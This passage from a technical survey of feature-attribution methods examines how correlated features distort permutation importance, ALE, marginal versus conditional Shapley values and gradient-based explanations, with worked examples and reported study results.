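A second repair is to delete the column, train a new model on the rest, and compare the two models' errors on rows that neither was trained on. Neither model has to make predictions for impossible rows. However, the method requires training an extra model for every feature, or 561 models for the 561-column activity table. The score also measures how well the learning algorithm can do without the feature rather than how the original model uses it.

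Another option is to shuffle the column before training the new model, which keeps the number of columns the same. Hooker and colleagues tried this on a table of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it without retraining but low when they retrained, probably because other columns, such as the month, carry much of the same information.

Shuffling a feature and retraining the model can still mislead in statistical tests. Hooker and colleagues added noise features that had a correlation of 0.7 with real ones but held no further information about the target. A test at the 5% level should flag such features as important about 5% of the time, but in many settings the rate was much higher, especially with many noise features. Drawing the replacement values from the correct conditional distribution brought the rate back to about 5%.

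### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are synthetic features that imitate the real ones. The analyst generates them without looking at the target and designs them so that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. A feature's importance is then the rise in error when its knockoff replaces it. In the test with noise features, knockoffs also kept the false alarm rate near 5%.

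Making knockoffs requires a good model of how the features are distributed. The usual software matches only means and covariances, so Borgonovo and colleagues again converted the columns to normal distributions first. On the housing data, knockoffs were less effective than shuffling residuals, reducing ZN's importance only to 54. A knockoff may also resemble the original feature so closely that swapping them tests very little. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.95, the standard construction gives each a knockoff whose correlation with the original is 0.9.

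### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) replace one large change to a feature with many small ones. To measure the effect of income in the bank's model, an analyst would:

1. Divide the range of incomes into intervals that each contain about the same number of applicants.
2. For each applicant, compute the model's output with income at the top and at the bottom of the applicant's own interval, leaving the other features alone.
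3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, which gives a curve of output against income.

The variance of this curve over the applicants is an importance score. This score leaves out much of the effect of interactions, so Zhu and Apley also developed a version that adds up the differences along paths of similar rows without averaging them first. For a linear model, both versions equal the squared weight times the feature's variance, regardless of how correlated the features are.

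Zhu and Apley tested permutation, marginal Shapley and ALE scores on 100 neural networks, each trained on 200 rows with two nearly identical features of about equal importance. The largest gap between the two features' scores was 0.20 against 0.93 for permutation, 0.69 against 0.005 for marginal Shapley, and 0.20 against 0.38 for ALE. In another test, using a random forest and 10,000 rows, two features had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation ranked the less important one higher, while ALE ranked them correctly. ALE was also faster, taking at most about 3 seconds per feature, while permutation with 50 repeats took 10 seconds to a minute.

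Changing a feature in small steps reduces extrapolation but cannot always prevent it. If two columns are exact copies, changing only one of them by any amount produces a row that does not occur in the data.

### How much a redundant feature should score

Every repair that preserves the dependence between features has a cost, which is that an important feature can look unimportant. For a linear model with two standard normal features, Zhu and Apley show that conditional permutation gives a feature with weight β a score of

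2β²(1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.95, the conditional score is a tenth of the ordinary permutation score, and it approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the exact scores for the ten-feature simulation. Correlation reduces the conditional score of x₁ from 0.167 to 0.033, below the 0.044 of x₇, although x₁ has twice the weight of x₇. Dropping x₁ and refitting the model has the same effect, because x₂ can replace most of what x₁ contributed.

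Hooker and colleagues accept this underestimate and recommend conditional replacement, ideally with retraining. Zhu and Apley consider it as serious a fault as extrapolation, because they want to explain a given function, and a change of one unit in x₁ alters that function's output by the same amount however strongly x₁ correlates with x₂. This disagreement also affects how researchers judge the repairs. Borgonovo and colleagues tested two simpler ALE scores, one of which rated x₁ and x₂ the same as x₃, x₄ and x₅. They counted this as a failure to reflect the correlation, but Zhu and Apley would want this result.

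The low score is sometimes correct. Strobl and colleagues give the example of hospitals where deaths after surgery rise with the rate of complications. The relationship disappears among patients who are equally ill, so the complication rate adds little once the severity of illness is known, and a conditional score shows this. Geneticists may instead prefer higher scores for correlated genetic markers, because *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* notes that these can help to locate the part of the genome that matters. A conditional score or refitting therefore suits an analyst who wants to know what a feature adds to the others, while ALE is better for describing the model's function.

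Two calculations help detect an underestimate. In a linear model, multiplying the refitting score by the variance inflation factor restores the feature's squared weight times its variance. For other models, Hooker and colleagues recommend removing correlated features together and refitting. If two standard normal features each have a weight of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, removing one raises the squared error by 0.19, but removing both raises it by 3.8.

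### Checking masked inputs with a classifier

An analyst can test for off-distribution inputs by training a classifier to tell masked rows from real ones. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) credits Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2017) with a general test of this kind for comparing two sets of data. For masking, it works as follows:

1. Divide the rows at random into two halves. Leave one half unchanged and shuffle the chosen feature in the other, using the same rule as the attribution method.
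2. Label the rows as real or masked, and train a classifier on most of them.
3. Measure its accuracy on the remaining rows. An accuracy near 50% means that it cannot tell them apart.
4. Repeat the procedure without masking to see how far the accuracy strays from 50% by chance.

The classifier must be able to combine features, as a random forest can. Shuffling leaves the distribution of each column unchanged, so the accuracy of a logistic regression with one term per column would stay near 50% no matter how strongly the features depend on each other. For the two normal features, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of 53% at a correlation of 0.2 and 81% at 0.95. Accuracy stays below 100% because shuffling often produces a plausible pair by chance.

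The test does not work when masking sets a feature to a constant such as its mean. Every masked row then has the same value for that feature, which the classifier can recognise even if the features are independent. Comparing the Mahalanobis distances of masked and real rows, or their distances to the nearest training row, is better in that case.

High accuracy means the model has to extrapolate, but the extrapolation may still be correct, as it was for the linear model in the simulation. So the next step is to compare the model's predictions on masked and real rows. When Borgonovo and colleagues did this for the housing regression, shuffling ZN produced a long tail of extreme predictions, and most of that tail disappeared when they shuffled only the residuals.

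## Choosing what to put in place of a masked feature

Computing Shapley values involves masking every possible combination of features, so the rule for filling in missing values affects them even more than it affects permutation importance. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement only as an approximation. Researchers still disagree about which is right.

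### The formula and its two value functions

A value function v(S) gives the model's expected output when only the features in a set S are known. With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The last bracket is the change in expected output when feature i becomes known. The fraction before it is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two features alone, and 1/3 for both together.

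The two replacement rules give different value functions. Write x_S for the known values of the input and X_R for the remaining features, which vary at random:

Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

An analyst computes the marginal version by copying the known values into many rows of the data and averaging the model's outputs. In the conditional version, the average covers only rows that already have those values.

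If the features are independent, the known values carry no information about the others, so the two averages are equal. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the function x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and three independent standard normal features. At the input (1, 1, 1), both versions give scores of (1, 2, 3). Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree in general only when the features are independent.

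### One model, two sets of scores

A model computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it receives x₂ but does not use it. Both features are standard normal, and their correlation is 0.9. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, while the average output is 0. The Shapley values of the two features must sum to the difference, which is 1.

The value functions differ only when x₂ is the one known feature. In that case, x₁ still averages 0 under marginal replacement, but under conditional replacement its expected value given x₂ = 1 is ρ · 1 = 0.9.

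| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two features have two orders, and each order has a weight of one half. Marginal replacement gives

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

and conditional replacement gives

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.55

φ₂ = ½ (0.9 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.45

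Both pairs add up to 1, so both satisfy completeness. But conditional replacement gives almost half the credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. If x₂ were −1 instead of 1, the conditional scores would be 1.45 for x₁ and −0.45 for x₂, although the output would still be 1.

### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the right quantity is Lundberg and Lee's approximation rather than their definition. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. A person's income may be related to their debt, but typing a different income into the program does not change the number in the debt field. The program's inputs cause its output, so the way to measure an input's effect is to set it and leave the others unchanged, which statisticians call an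 intervention.

In the example, setting x₂ to 1 leaves the average output at 0. Among people whose x₂ is 1, the average output is 0.9, but only because their x₁ is also high. Conditional replacement therefore credits x₂ with an effect of x₁. Marginal replacement measures the effect of setting x₂, and it requires no knowledge of how the characteristics influence each other in the real world.

Supporters also want a score of zero for any feature the model does not use. Shapley's original rules do not guarantee this, because they apply to the value function v rather than to the model. Under conditional replacement, knowing x₂ changes v from 0 to 0.9, so x₂ can receive a nonzero score even though the model does not use it.

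Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that conditional replacement is fundamentally flawed because it turns a correlation into causal links in both directions. The argument starts from causal versions of Shapley values that use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the example, these give scores of (1, 0) if x₁ causes x₂ and (0.1, 0.9) if x₂ causes x₁. The average is (0.55, 0.45), the same as the conditional result. However, the Shapley formula for two features always averages over the two orders, so the arithmetic does not show that anyone has assumed causation. The argument is a reason not to read conditional scores as effects, but it does not rule out reading them as information.

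When the causal relationships are known, another option is available. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines v(S) as the expected output after an intervention on the real characteristics, so the change also affects whatever they cause. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 raises x₁ to 0.9 on average, and the scores are (0.55, 0.45). If x₁ causes x₂, or if something else causes both, the scores are (1, 0).

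Marginal replacement suits an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan and what would change the decision. If f is the bank's risk score, lowering x₁ from 1 to 0 in the application reduces the score by 1, while the same change to x₂ has no effect. The marginal attributions match these changes, but the conditional attributions make both columns appear to matter.

Chen and colleagues tested this use on loan records from LendingClub, a site where people lend to each other. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when the ranking used marginal Shapley values. This result follows largely from the design, because in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change from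 setting a feature to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature while the others stay fixed, which is often untrue of real finances.

### The case for conditional replacement

The main argument against marginal replacement is that its scores depend on the model's behaviour where it has no data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that many different functions can give identical outputs on every real row. For example, if two columns always hold the same value, the functions x₁ and x₂ give the same output on all real data. At the input (1, 1), marginal replacement gives the scores (1, 0) for the first function and (0, 1) for the second, while conditional replacement gives (0.5, 0.5) for both. Janzing and colleagues use a similar pair of identical columns as evidence against conditional replacement,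 because an unused column gets credit. Frye and colleagues see this as an advantage, because models that make the same predictions get the same explanation.

Rozenfeld regards extrapolation as a practical problem that analysts can partly fix, but it can produce clearly wrong explanations. Frye and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated rows of 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite number, which made these rows outliers. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual rows, identified every outlier. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five highest scores to the first five features.

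With marginal replacement, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement failed far less often, because marginal replacement mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1 and so creates new outliers while explaining an existing one. However, the researchers knew the exact conditional distributions, which an analyst of real data would not.

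Conditional scores can also show how features relate to the target if the model is accurate. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from ten yes-or-no columns about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of columns and calculated how much accuracy each column added on average. The original forest's conditional scores agreed with these averages, but its marginal scores did not.

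Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage for conditional scores in a search for genes. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and give the others a weight of zero. They found more of the 40 genes when they ranked genes by conditional scores than when they used marginal scores.

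Marginal scores from an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight among correlated features, did about as well as conditional replacement. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who cares about the target can therefore change the model instead of the value function.

### Auditing for indirect use of a protected attribute

Suppose that x₂ in the example is an applicant's age, which the bank is not allowed to use, and x₁ is a column that closely follows age. Age has a marginal score of 0, the correct answer if the auditor is asking whether the formula uses the age column. Its conditional score is 0.45 because the bank's scores still vary with age. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional scores this way for attributes that a model leaves out, such as body mass index in their example.

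A conditional score is a limited measure of indirect use because it does not show whether x₁ is a legitimate reason for the decision or just a substitute for age, and it shrinks as the number of substitutes grows. If the model had nine columns identical to age, the ten would share the credit equally and age would score 0.1, even though it completely determined the output. The conditional value function is more useful. In the example, v rises from 0 to 0.9 when age alone becomes known. This rise is the difference between the average output for applicants of that age and the average for everyone, which auditors can calculate without Shapley values.

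Frye and colleagues tested whether a company could hide its use of a protected attribute. They trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. The overall marginal score for sex fell to zero, but the conditional scores for the two networks were similar. The zero may be correct, since the new network may have stopped using the sex column, but it would mislead anyone who took it as proof that the predictions no longer differed between men and women.

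A more serious kind of manipulation can make the marginal score false even as a description of the function. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work on models that rely only on a sensitive feature, such as race, for every realistic input. The researchers changed how these models behave on unrealistic inputs, which marginal replacement creates in large numbers, and the sensitive feature then received no credit. As a compromise, the paper proposes restricting marginal replacement to the region that contains data. An auditor who cannot trust the model's builder should not rely on ordinary marginal scores.

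### Estimating conditional values

The conditional scores in the example were easy to compute because the distribution was known. With real data, an analyst has to estimate an average for every set of known features, and 11 columns have 2,048 such sets. Few rows, if any, will match the input exactly on several continuous columns.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, developed several ways to do this for SHAP, and others have added to them. The main approaches are:

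- **Gaussian.** Assume that the features are jointly normal, estimate their means and covariances, and draw the missing values from the resulting conditional distribution. In the example, x₁ given x₂ = 1 has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.
- **Copula.** Apply the Gaussian method with the rank conversion that Borgonovo and colleagues used for shuffling residuals.
- **Empirical.** Use training rows whose known features resemble those of the input.
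- **Generative model.** Train a model, such as a neural network, to produce plausible values for any set of missing features.
- **Regression.** Train a second model to predict the original model's output from the known features alone. A regression that minimises squared error predicts an average, and this average is v(S).

Each approach fails under different conditions. The Gaussian method would treat the cyclist's two coordinates as independent, because their correlation is zero, and would return the marginal scores. A Gaussian copula handles skewed columns but can still misrepresent features that are more strongly related at low values than at high ones. The empirical method runs out of similar rows as the number of known features grows. Generative models and regressions are more flexible, but they need enough data, and their errors affect the scores.

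Errors in the estimates are also easy to confuse with the dispute about which values to estimate. When Aas and colleagues call SHAP's usual scores inaccurate, they mean that the scores are far from the exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues would say that estimating those values more accurately makes the explanation worse.

### Foundation models as estimators

Regression works best with a separate model for each set of known features, but training thousands of models is slow. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoided this training by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Given a table of examples, TabPFN predicts the target value for each new row without further training.

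Olsen and Christensen first simulated eight normally distributed features, with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbouring features, so that the exact Shapley values were known. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method. The Gaussian and copula methods were even more accurate, but the data matched their assumptions, and they became notably worse when the researchers used a different distribution.

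The exact values of v(S) are unknown for real datasets, so the researchers measured the average squared difference between the model's actual output and the estimate of v(S). Lower is better, but even a perfect estimate would have some error, because a few known features rarely determine the output. The table gives results for marginal replacement, for separate random forests, and for the best version of TabPFN with a separate prediction for each set.

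| Data | Columns | Average absolute correlation | Marginal | Random forests | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (shellfish) | 7 | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.239 | 1.135 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult (census) | 14 | 0.06 (numerical columns) | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

Marginal replacement is a very poor substitute for conditional replacement on the abalone table, where the columns are strongly correlated. TabPFN did well on the abalone and diabetes tables, where the models being explained were smooth functions. The wine model was a random forest, whose output changes in steps. Random forests predicted this output much better than TabPFN, whose error on the wine table was nearly double theirs and close to that of marginal replacement. Olsen and Christensen nevertheless describe TabPFN as only marginally worse where it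 is not the best method.

TabPFN's largest benefit is speed. Explaining the predictions for 162 people from the Adult table took about 11 hours with a single TabPFN prediction per set and three days with an average of eight predictions per set. The most accurate method, which used boosted trees, took 35 days. TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on ordinary processors, so these times are not directly comparable.

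Olsen and Christensen also tried the shortcut of giving TabPFN the whole table and marking the unknown features of the new rows as missing. With one version of TabPFN, this raised the error on the abalone table from about 1.1 to between 5 and 6. They suspect that this version was trained on few tables with entire columns missing.

### How certain is a conditional score?

Most software returns a conditional score without a margin of error. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) develops confidence intervals for a global version of the score. This version measures how much the squared error between v(S) and the model's output falls when a feature becomes known, averaged over all orders of adding features. In a linear model with independent standard normal features, a feature's global score is its squared weight.

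If an analyst estimates v(S) from a small random sample, the sampling noise biases the estimate of this squared error upwards. Gnasso splits the sample into two halves, estimates v(S) from each, and multiplies the two estimates' differences from the model's output. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average.

Gnasso tested the intervals on simulated tables of 500 rows and five features. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. This coverage was between 91% and 96% for independent features, but when two features had a correlation of 0.9, it fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. The intervals were too narrow, and collecting more rows did not fix this. Assuming the wrong copula also reduced coverage for a dependent pair, to 80% and 88%. Conditional scores are therefore least certain for strongly correlated features, the same features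 that make the choice of value function important. Gnasso recommends scoring features with a correlation of about 0.9 or higher as a group, or estimating the margin of error by resampling the data.

A feature can have a narrow interval even if the model does not use it. In another simulation, the function was 2x₁ + x₃, and the unused feature x₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The exact conditional importance was 2.72 for x₁ and 1.28 for x₂, while the marginal importance was 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional test found x₂ significant in all 60 repetitions. The marginal test did so in 5% of them, which is the expected false-positive rate for a test at the 5% level. Gnasso does not treat either result as an error, since the two versions measure different things.

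### Exact relations between columns

Estimated conditional distributions can still produce impossible rows. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) addresses this for columns that follow exact rules, such as a life stage that depends only on age. The method collects rules from the structure of the original database and from the table itself, and an analyst checks them. It then applies the rules whenever it fills in masked values. If age is known to be 35, for example, life stage has to be "middle". Columns without rules still get marginal replacement.

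In one example, ordinary SHAP ranked life stage as the main reason a loan applicant was rejected, partly because it combined an age of 35 with the life stage "older". RelShap gave life stage a score of zero and ranked age first.

Lee and colleagues then tested the methods on a known function of two columns, age and life stage. For real rows, the output was 1 if age was above 50 and 0 otherwise. For impossible combinations, they added a term that depended on life stage and gradually increased it. Marginal replacement broke the rule in 31.8% of cases, an estimated conditional distribution in 4.8%, and the method that restricts marginal replacement to the data region in 5.1%. RelShap never broke it and always gave age the higher score, while the other methods sometimes ranked life stage first.

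The test is less fair to conditional replacement than it looks. If everyone in the "older" group is over 50, life stage alone determines the output for those people. Exact conditional scores would then give the two columns equal credit, so small estimation errors could put either one first. The result is stronger evidence against using impossible inputs than against sharing credit between related columns. RelShap also depends on its rules being correct, and some apparent rules in a small table may be coincidences.

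### What analysts made of the scores

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice matters to people who use the scores. They showed eight versions of Shapley values to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 decisions on cases from five datasets. The display was the same each time, and some cases came without an explanation.

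Participants rated marginal and conditional scores similarly clear. The odds of a "clear" rating were 1.18 times those of the average explanation for marginal scores and 1.23 times for conditional scores, and neither difference from the average was statistically significant. The version rated clearest, at 1.52 times the average odds, draws each missing feature separately and so ignores even the dependence among the missing features. The version rated least clear, at 0.57 times the average odds, sets missing features to zero.

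Conditional scores multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58 compared with no explanation, while marginal scores had no clear effect. But no version made decisions measurably more accurate. For conditional scores, the odds ratio for a correct decision was 0.99, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.4, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. The study used a simple approximation to conditional replacement, and better estimates might have a different effect. Still, analysts' confidence in an explanation is poor evidence that it uses the right value function.

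### From question to value function

| Question | Value function | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model give this output, and which input would change it? | Marginal | Whether the model gives sensible outputs for the filled-in rows |
| Do the outputs vary with an attribute that the model does not use? | Conditional, with the attribute as an extra column | The average output for each group |
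| Which features carry information about the target? | Conditional, or marginal with a model that spreads weight | The model's accuracy on new data |
| What would happen if a person's circumstances really changed? | Causal | Whether the assumed causes are right |

Replacement values should satisfy any exact rules that the columns follow, whichever question the analyst is asking. For the conditional version, comparing two estimators is also worthwhile, because a ranking that changes between them is not reliable.

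Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting these assumptions along with the scores, which is especially important because the choice is often a software default. Gnasso notes that recent releases of Tree SHAP, a fast version for tree ensembles, use marginal replacement unless the analyst selects another method. The alternative uses the paths through the trees, and Frye and colleagues found that its scores were closer to the marginal values than to the conditional ones.

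## Reading gradients when inputs move together

Gradient methods do not fill in missing values, so they avoid the choice between marginal and conditional replacement. However, each slope describes a change in one feature while the others stay fixed. Strongly correlated data contain few examples of such a change, so they do little to constrain the slope during training, even though software can compute it exactly from the trained model.

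### Two models with nearly the same output

Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of ρ, and a model computes

f(x₁, x₂) = (½ + c) · x₁ + (½ − c) · x₂

where c is a constant that training has to determine. The gradient is (0.5, 0.5) if c is 0 and (1.5, −0.5) if c is 1. Changing c from 0 to 1 adds x₁ − x₂ to the output, and this term has a variance of

1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ)

With independent features, the difference between the two models' outputs has a variance of 2, so the models make very different predictions. At a correlation of 0.99, the variance is only 0.02. The outputs then typically differ by about 0.14, while each has a standard deviation of about 1. The models make almost the same predictions on real data, but their slopes for x₂ have opposite signs.

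Both gradients are correct for their own functions. If someone raised x₂ by one unit and left x₁ alone, the second model's output would fall by 0.5. But people with a high x₂ still tend to get high outputs from that model, because their x₁ is usually high too. Someone whose x₂ is one unit above average has an expected output of 1.5 × 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.985. The negative slope may be useful, since a model can use one feature to cancel noise in another.

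Correlation also makes c hard to estimate. Suppose an analyst fits c by least squares to 100 rows, and the target contains noise with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of c is 1/√(100 · 2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.07 for independent features and 0.71 at a correlation of 0.99. At that correlation, the analyst would need 100 times as many rows to estimate c as precisely as with independent features. This imprecision is one reason feature rankings can change between trained models.

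### Slopes that training never corrects

If the two columns are identical, the data provide no information about c, and the result depends on the initial weights. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. With identical columns, the error depends only on the sum of the two weights, so every step changes both by the same amount. If the target equals x₁, training from weights of (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training from (1, −1) ends at (1.5, −0.5).

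*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) derives the general rule for linear regression. The slope keeps its starting value in any direction in which the data do not vary. In a direction in which they vary slightly, the number of rows needed to control the slope and the training time both grow in inverse proportion to the variance. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.99, the variance is 1.99 along the line x₁ = x₂ and 0.01 across it, so gradient descent corrects errors across the line about 200 times more slowly than along it. In the paper's experiments, nonlinear networks needed many more rows than linear ones.

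Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace and that training changes only the first layer's weights. The parts of those weights that point away from the data then stay at their random starting values. With high probability, the part of the gradient that points away from the data has a length of at least

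√( ½ · share of active units · share of directions without data )

If half the hidden units are active and the data leave 90% of the directions empty, the minimum is about 0.47, no matter how long training lasts. Real images fit the assumption of empty directions only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal components account for 95% of the variance, and the other 93% of components account for the remaining 5%.

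Melamed and colleagues also show that starting with smaller weights, or penalising large ones, reduces these leftover slopes. In the two-feature example, the penalty favours (0.5, 0.5) over (1.5, −0.5) because the squared weights sum to 0.5 rather than 2.5. This makes the gradient more stable, but the choice between the two pairs comes from the penalty, not the data.

Exact relationships in tables create the same problem. In the spending table, a model could add 5 × (sum of the ten categories − total) to its output without changing any prediction. This would raise the slope for every category by 5 and lower the slope for the total by 5.

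### Projecting the gradient onto the data

One remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that points in a direction in which the data vary. With a correlation close to 1, the two features vary mainly along u = (1, 1)/√2. The projection of a gradient g onto this direction is (g · u) u. For the two models it gives

(0.5, 0.5) → (0.5, 0.5)

(1.5, −0.5) → (0.5, 0.5)

The projected gradients agree for every value of c. The discarded part of the second gradient, (1, −1), makes up 80% of that gradient's squared length, but at a correlation of 0.99 it accounts for only 2% of the output's variance.

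Like conditional replacement, projection can credit a feature the model doesn't use. If c is ½, the model is f = x₁, yet the projected gradient gives half the credit to x₂. Projection is also misleading when the features are independent, because the data then vary equally in every direction and the discarded term has a variance of 2.

In tables, the result also depends on units. Suppose an analyst records x₂ in units ten times smaller, so that its values are ten times larger. The data now vary mainly along (1, 10), and both gradients project to about (0.01, 0.1). A change of one standard deviation has a projected effect of 0.01 for x₁ and 0.99 for x₂, so nearly all the credit moves to x₂ although only the units have changed. The columns therefore need a common scale before the gradients are projected, as they do before principal component analysis.

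### Do gradients that follow the data explain better?

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on images in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. Realistic images are thought to lie near a curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. At each image, the tangent space contains the directions in which small changes keep the image realistic. The researchers projected each attribution onto the tangent space and divided the projection's length by the attribution's full length. This fraction is 1 if the attribution lies in the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to that space. In the two-feature example, the fraction is 1 for the gradient (0.5, 0.5) and 0.45 for (1.5, −0.5).

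The tangent space of real photographs is unknown, so they used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. For handwritten digits, they generated new 1,024-pixel images from ten numbers each, so they could calculate the tangent space exactly. For most of the other datasets, they replaced the original images with rebuilt ones. The six datasets were two versions of the digits, a set of handwritten letters and digits, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays, and photographs of the retina.

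On the smaller digit images, the expected fraction of a random vector's length that lies in the tangent space is about √(10/1,024), or 0.1. The raw gradient averaged 0.31 and input times gradient averaged 0.40. Even 0.40 is low, because only 16% of the squared length then lies in the tangent space. The raw gradient had the lowest fraction of the four methods on all six datasets, but it was always above chance. Input times gradient had the highest fraction on the smaller digits and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad had the highest on the letters and both medical datasets.

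Bordt and colleagues then showed people pairs of attribution maps without telling them what the maps were. In 300 comparisons on CIFAR-10, people said input times gradient highlighted the object better 217 times and the raw gradient 36 times. The average fraction was 0.43 for input times gradient and 0.27 for the raw gradient. In 600 comparisons of digit maps, people said the map with the higher fraction was more structured 315 times and the other map 143 times.

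These results show that maps with a higher fraction look better to people, but not that they describe the model more accurately. A random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, even though it has nothing to do with the model. The researchers therefore consider alignment with the tangent space necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

The fraction started at chance level, rose quickly in the first steps of training, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered slightly to cause errors, prevented this decline. It raised the gradient's average fraction on the smaller digits from 0.31 to 0.68 and also helped on the other datasets.

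High accuracy does not guarantee alignment. Bordt and colleagues constructed a classification problem on which a network makes no errors, although its gradient is perpendicular to the data at almost half the points. The data lie on a curve that alternates between running in the x₁ direction and at right angles to it, and the class depends only on whether x₁ is positive. The network uses only x₁, so its gradient always points along x₁. The example also casts doubt on alignment as a requirement, because projecting the gradient onto the curve would give x₁ a score of zero wherever x₁ stays constant, even though x₁ alone determines the class.

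### What SmoothGrad's noise does

Sarpong and Commey show that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose output for each input is an average of the original model's outputs for nearby inputs. The common variant that averages the absolute values of the gradients does not give the gradient of any blurred model.

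The noise is independent for each feature and equally strong in every direction, however correlated the features are. At a correlation of 0.99, the data have a standard deviation of 1.41 along the line x₁ = x₂ but only 0.1 across it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is small compared with the spread along the line but twice the spread across it. Adding this noise to real rows raises their average squared Mahalanobis distance from 2 to about 6, whereas with independent features it would rise only to 2.1. Much of the averaged gradient therefore comes from off-distribution inputs.

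An analyst could draw noise with the same correlations as the data, which would keep the copies realistic. But neither kind of noise can determine slopes that the data don't determine. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns (1.5, −0.5) for the second model whatever noise it uses. Averaging helps when slopes change erratically from one point to the next, because the changes partly cancel. That is probably why SmoothGrad had a higher fraction than the raw gradient in Bordt and colleagues' tests.

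The amount of noise is another source of uncertainty. Users set it by hand or by a rule of thumb, according to *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and Ma, 2024). *SAM* (2020) compared maps made with noise levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and found large differences for ordinary image networks. Maps from adversarially trained networks were much more consistent.

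### The straight path of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, and points on that line may be off-distribution. But if the features are jointly normal, no point on the line is further from the mean, in Mahalanobis distance, than its less typical endpoint. The problem arises when the baseline is unrealistic, such as a black picture, or when the data form curves, clusters or categories.

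The cyclist on the circular track is an example. The track has a radius of 1, and the rider's average position is the centre of the field, where nobody rides. Suppose a model's output includes the term

k · (x₁² + x₂² − 1)

which is zero everywhere on the track, so training cannot determine k. For a rider at (0, 1), integrated gradients with the average position as its baseline adds k to the score of x₂. With another point on the track, (1, 0), as the baseline, the term adds −k to the score of x₁ and k to that of x₂. The total is now correct, but the individual scores still depend on k.

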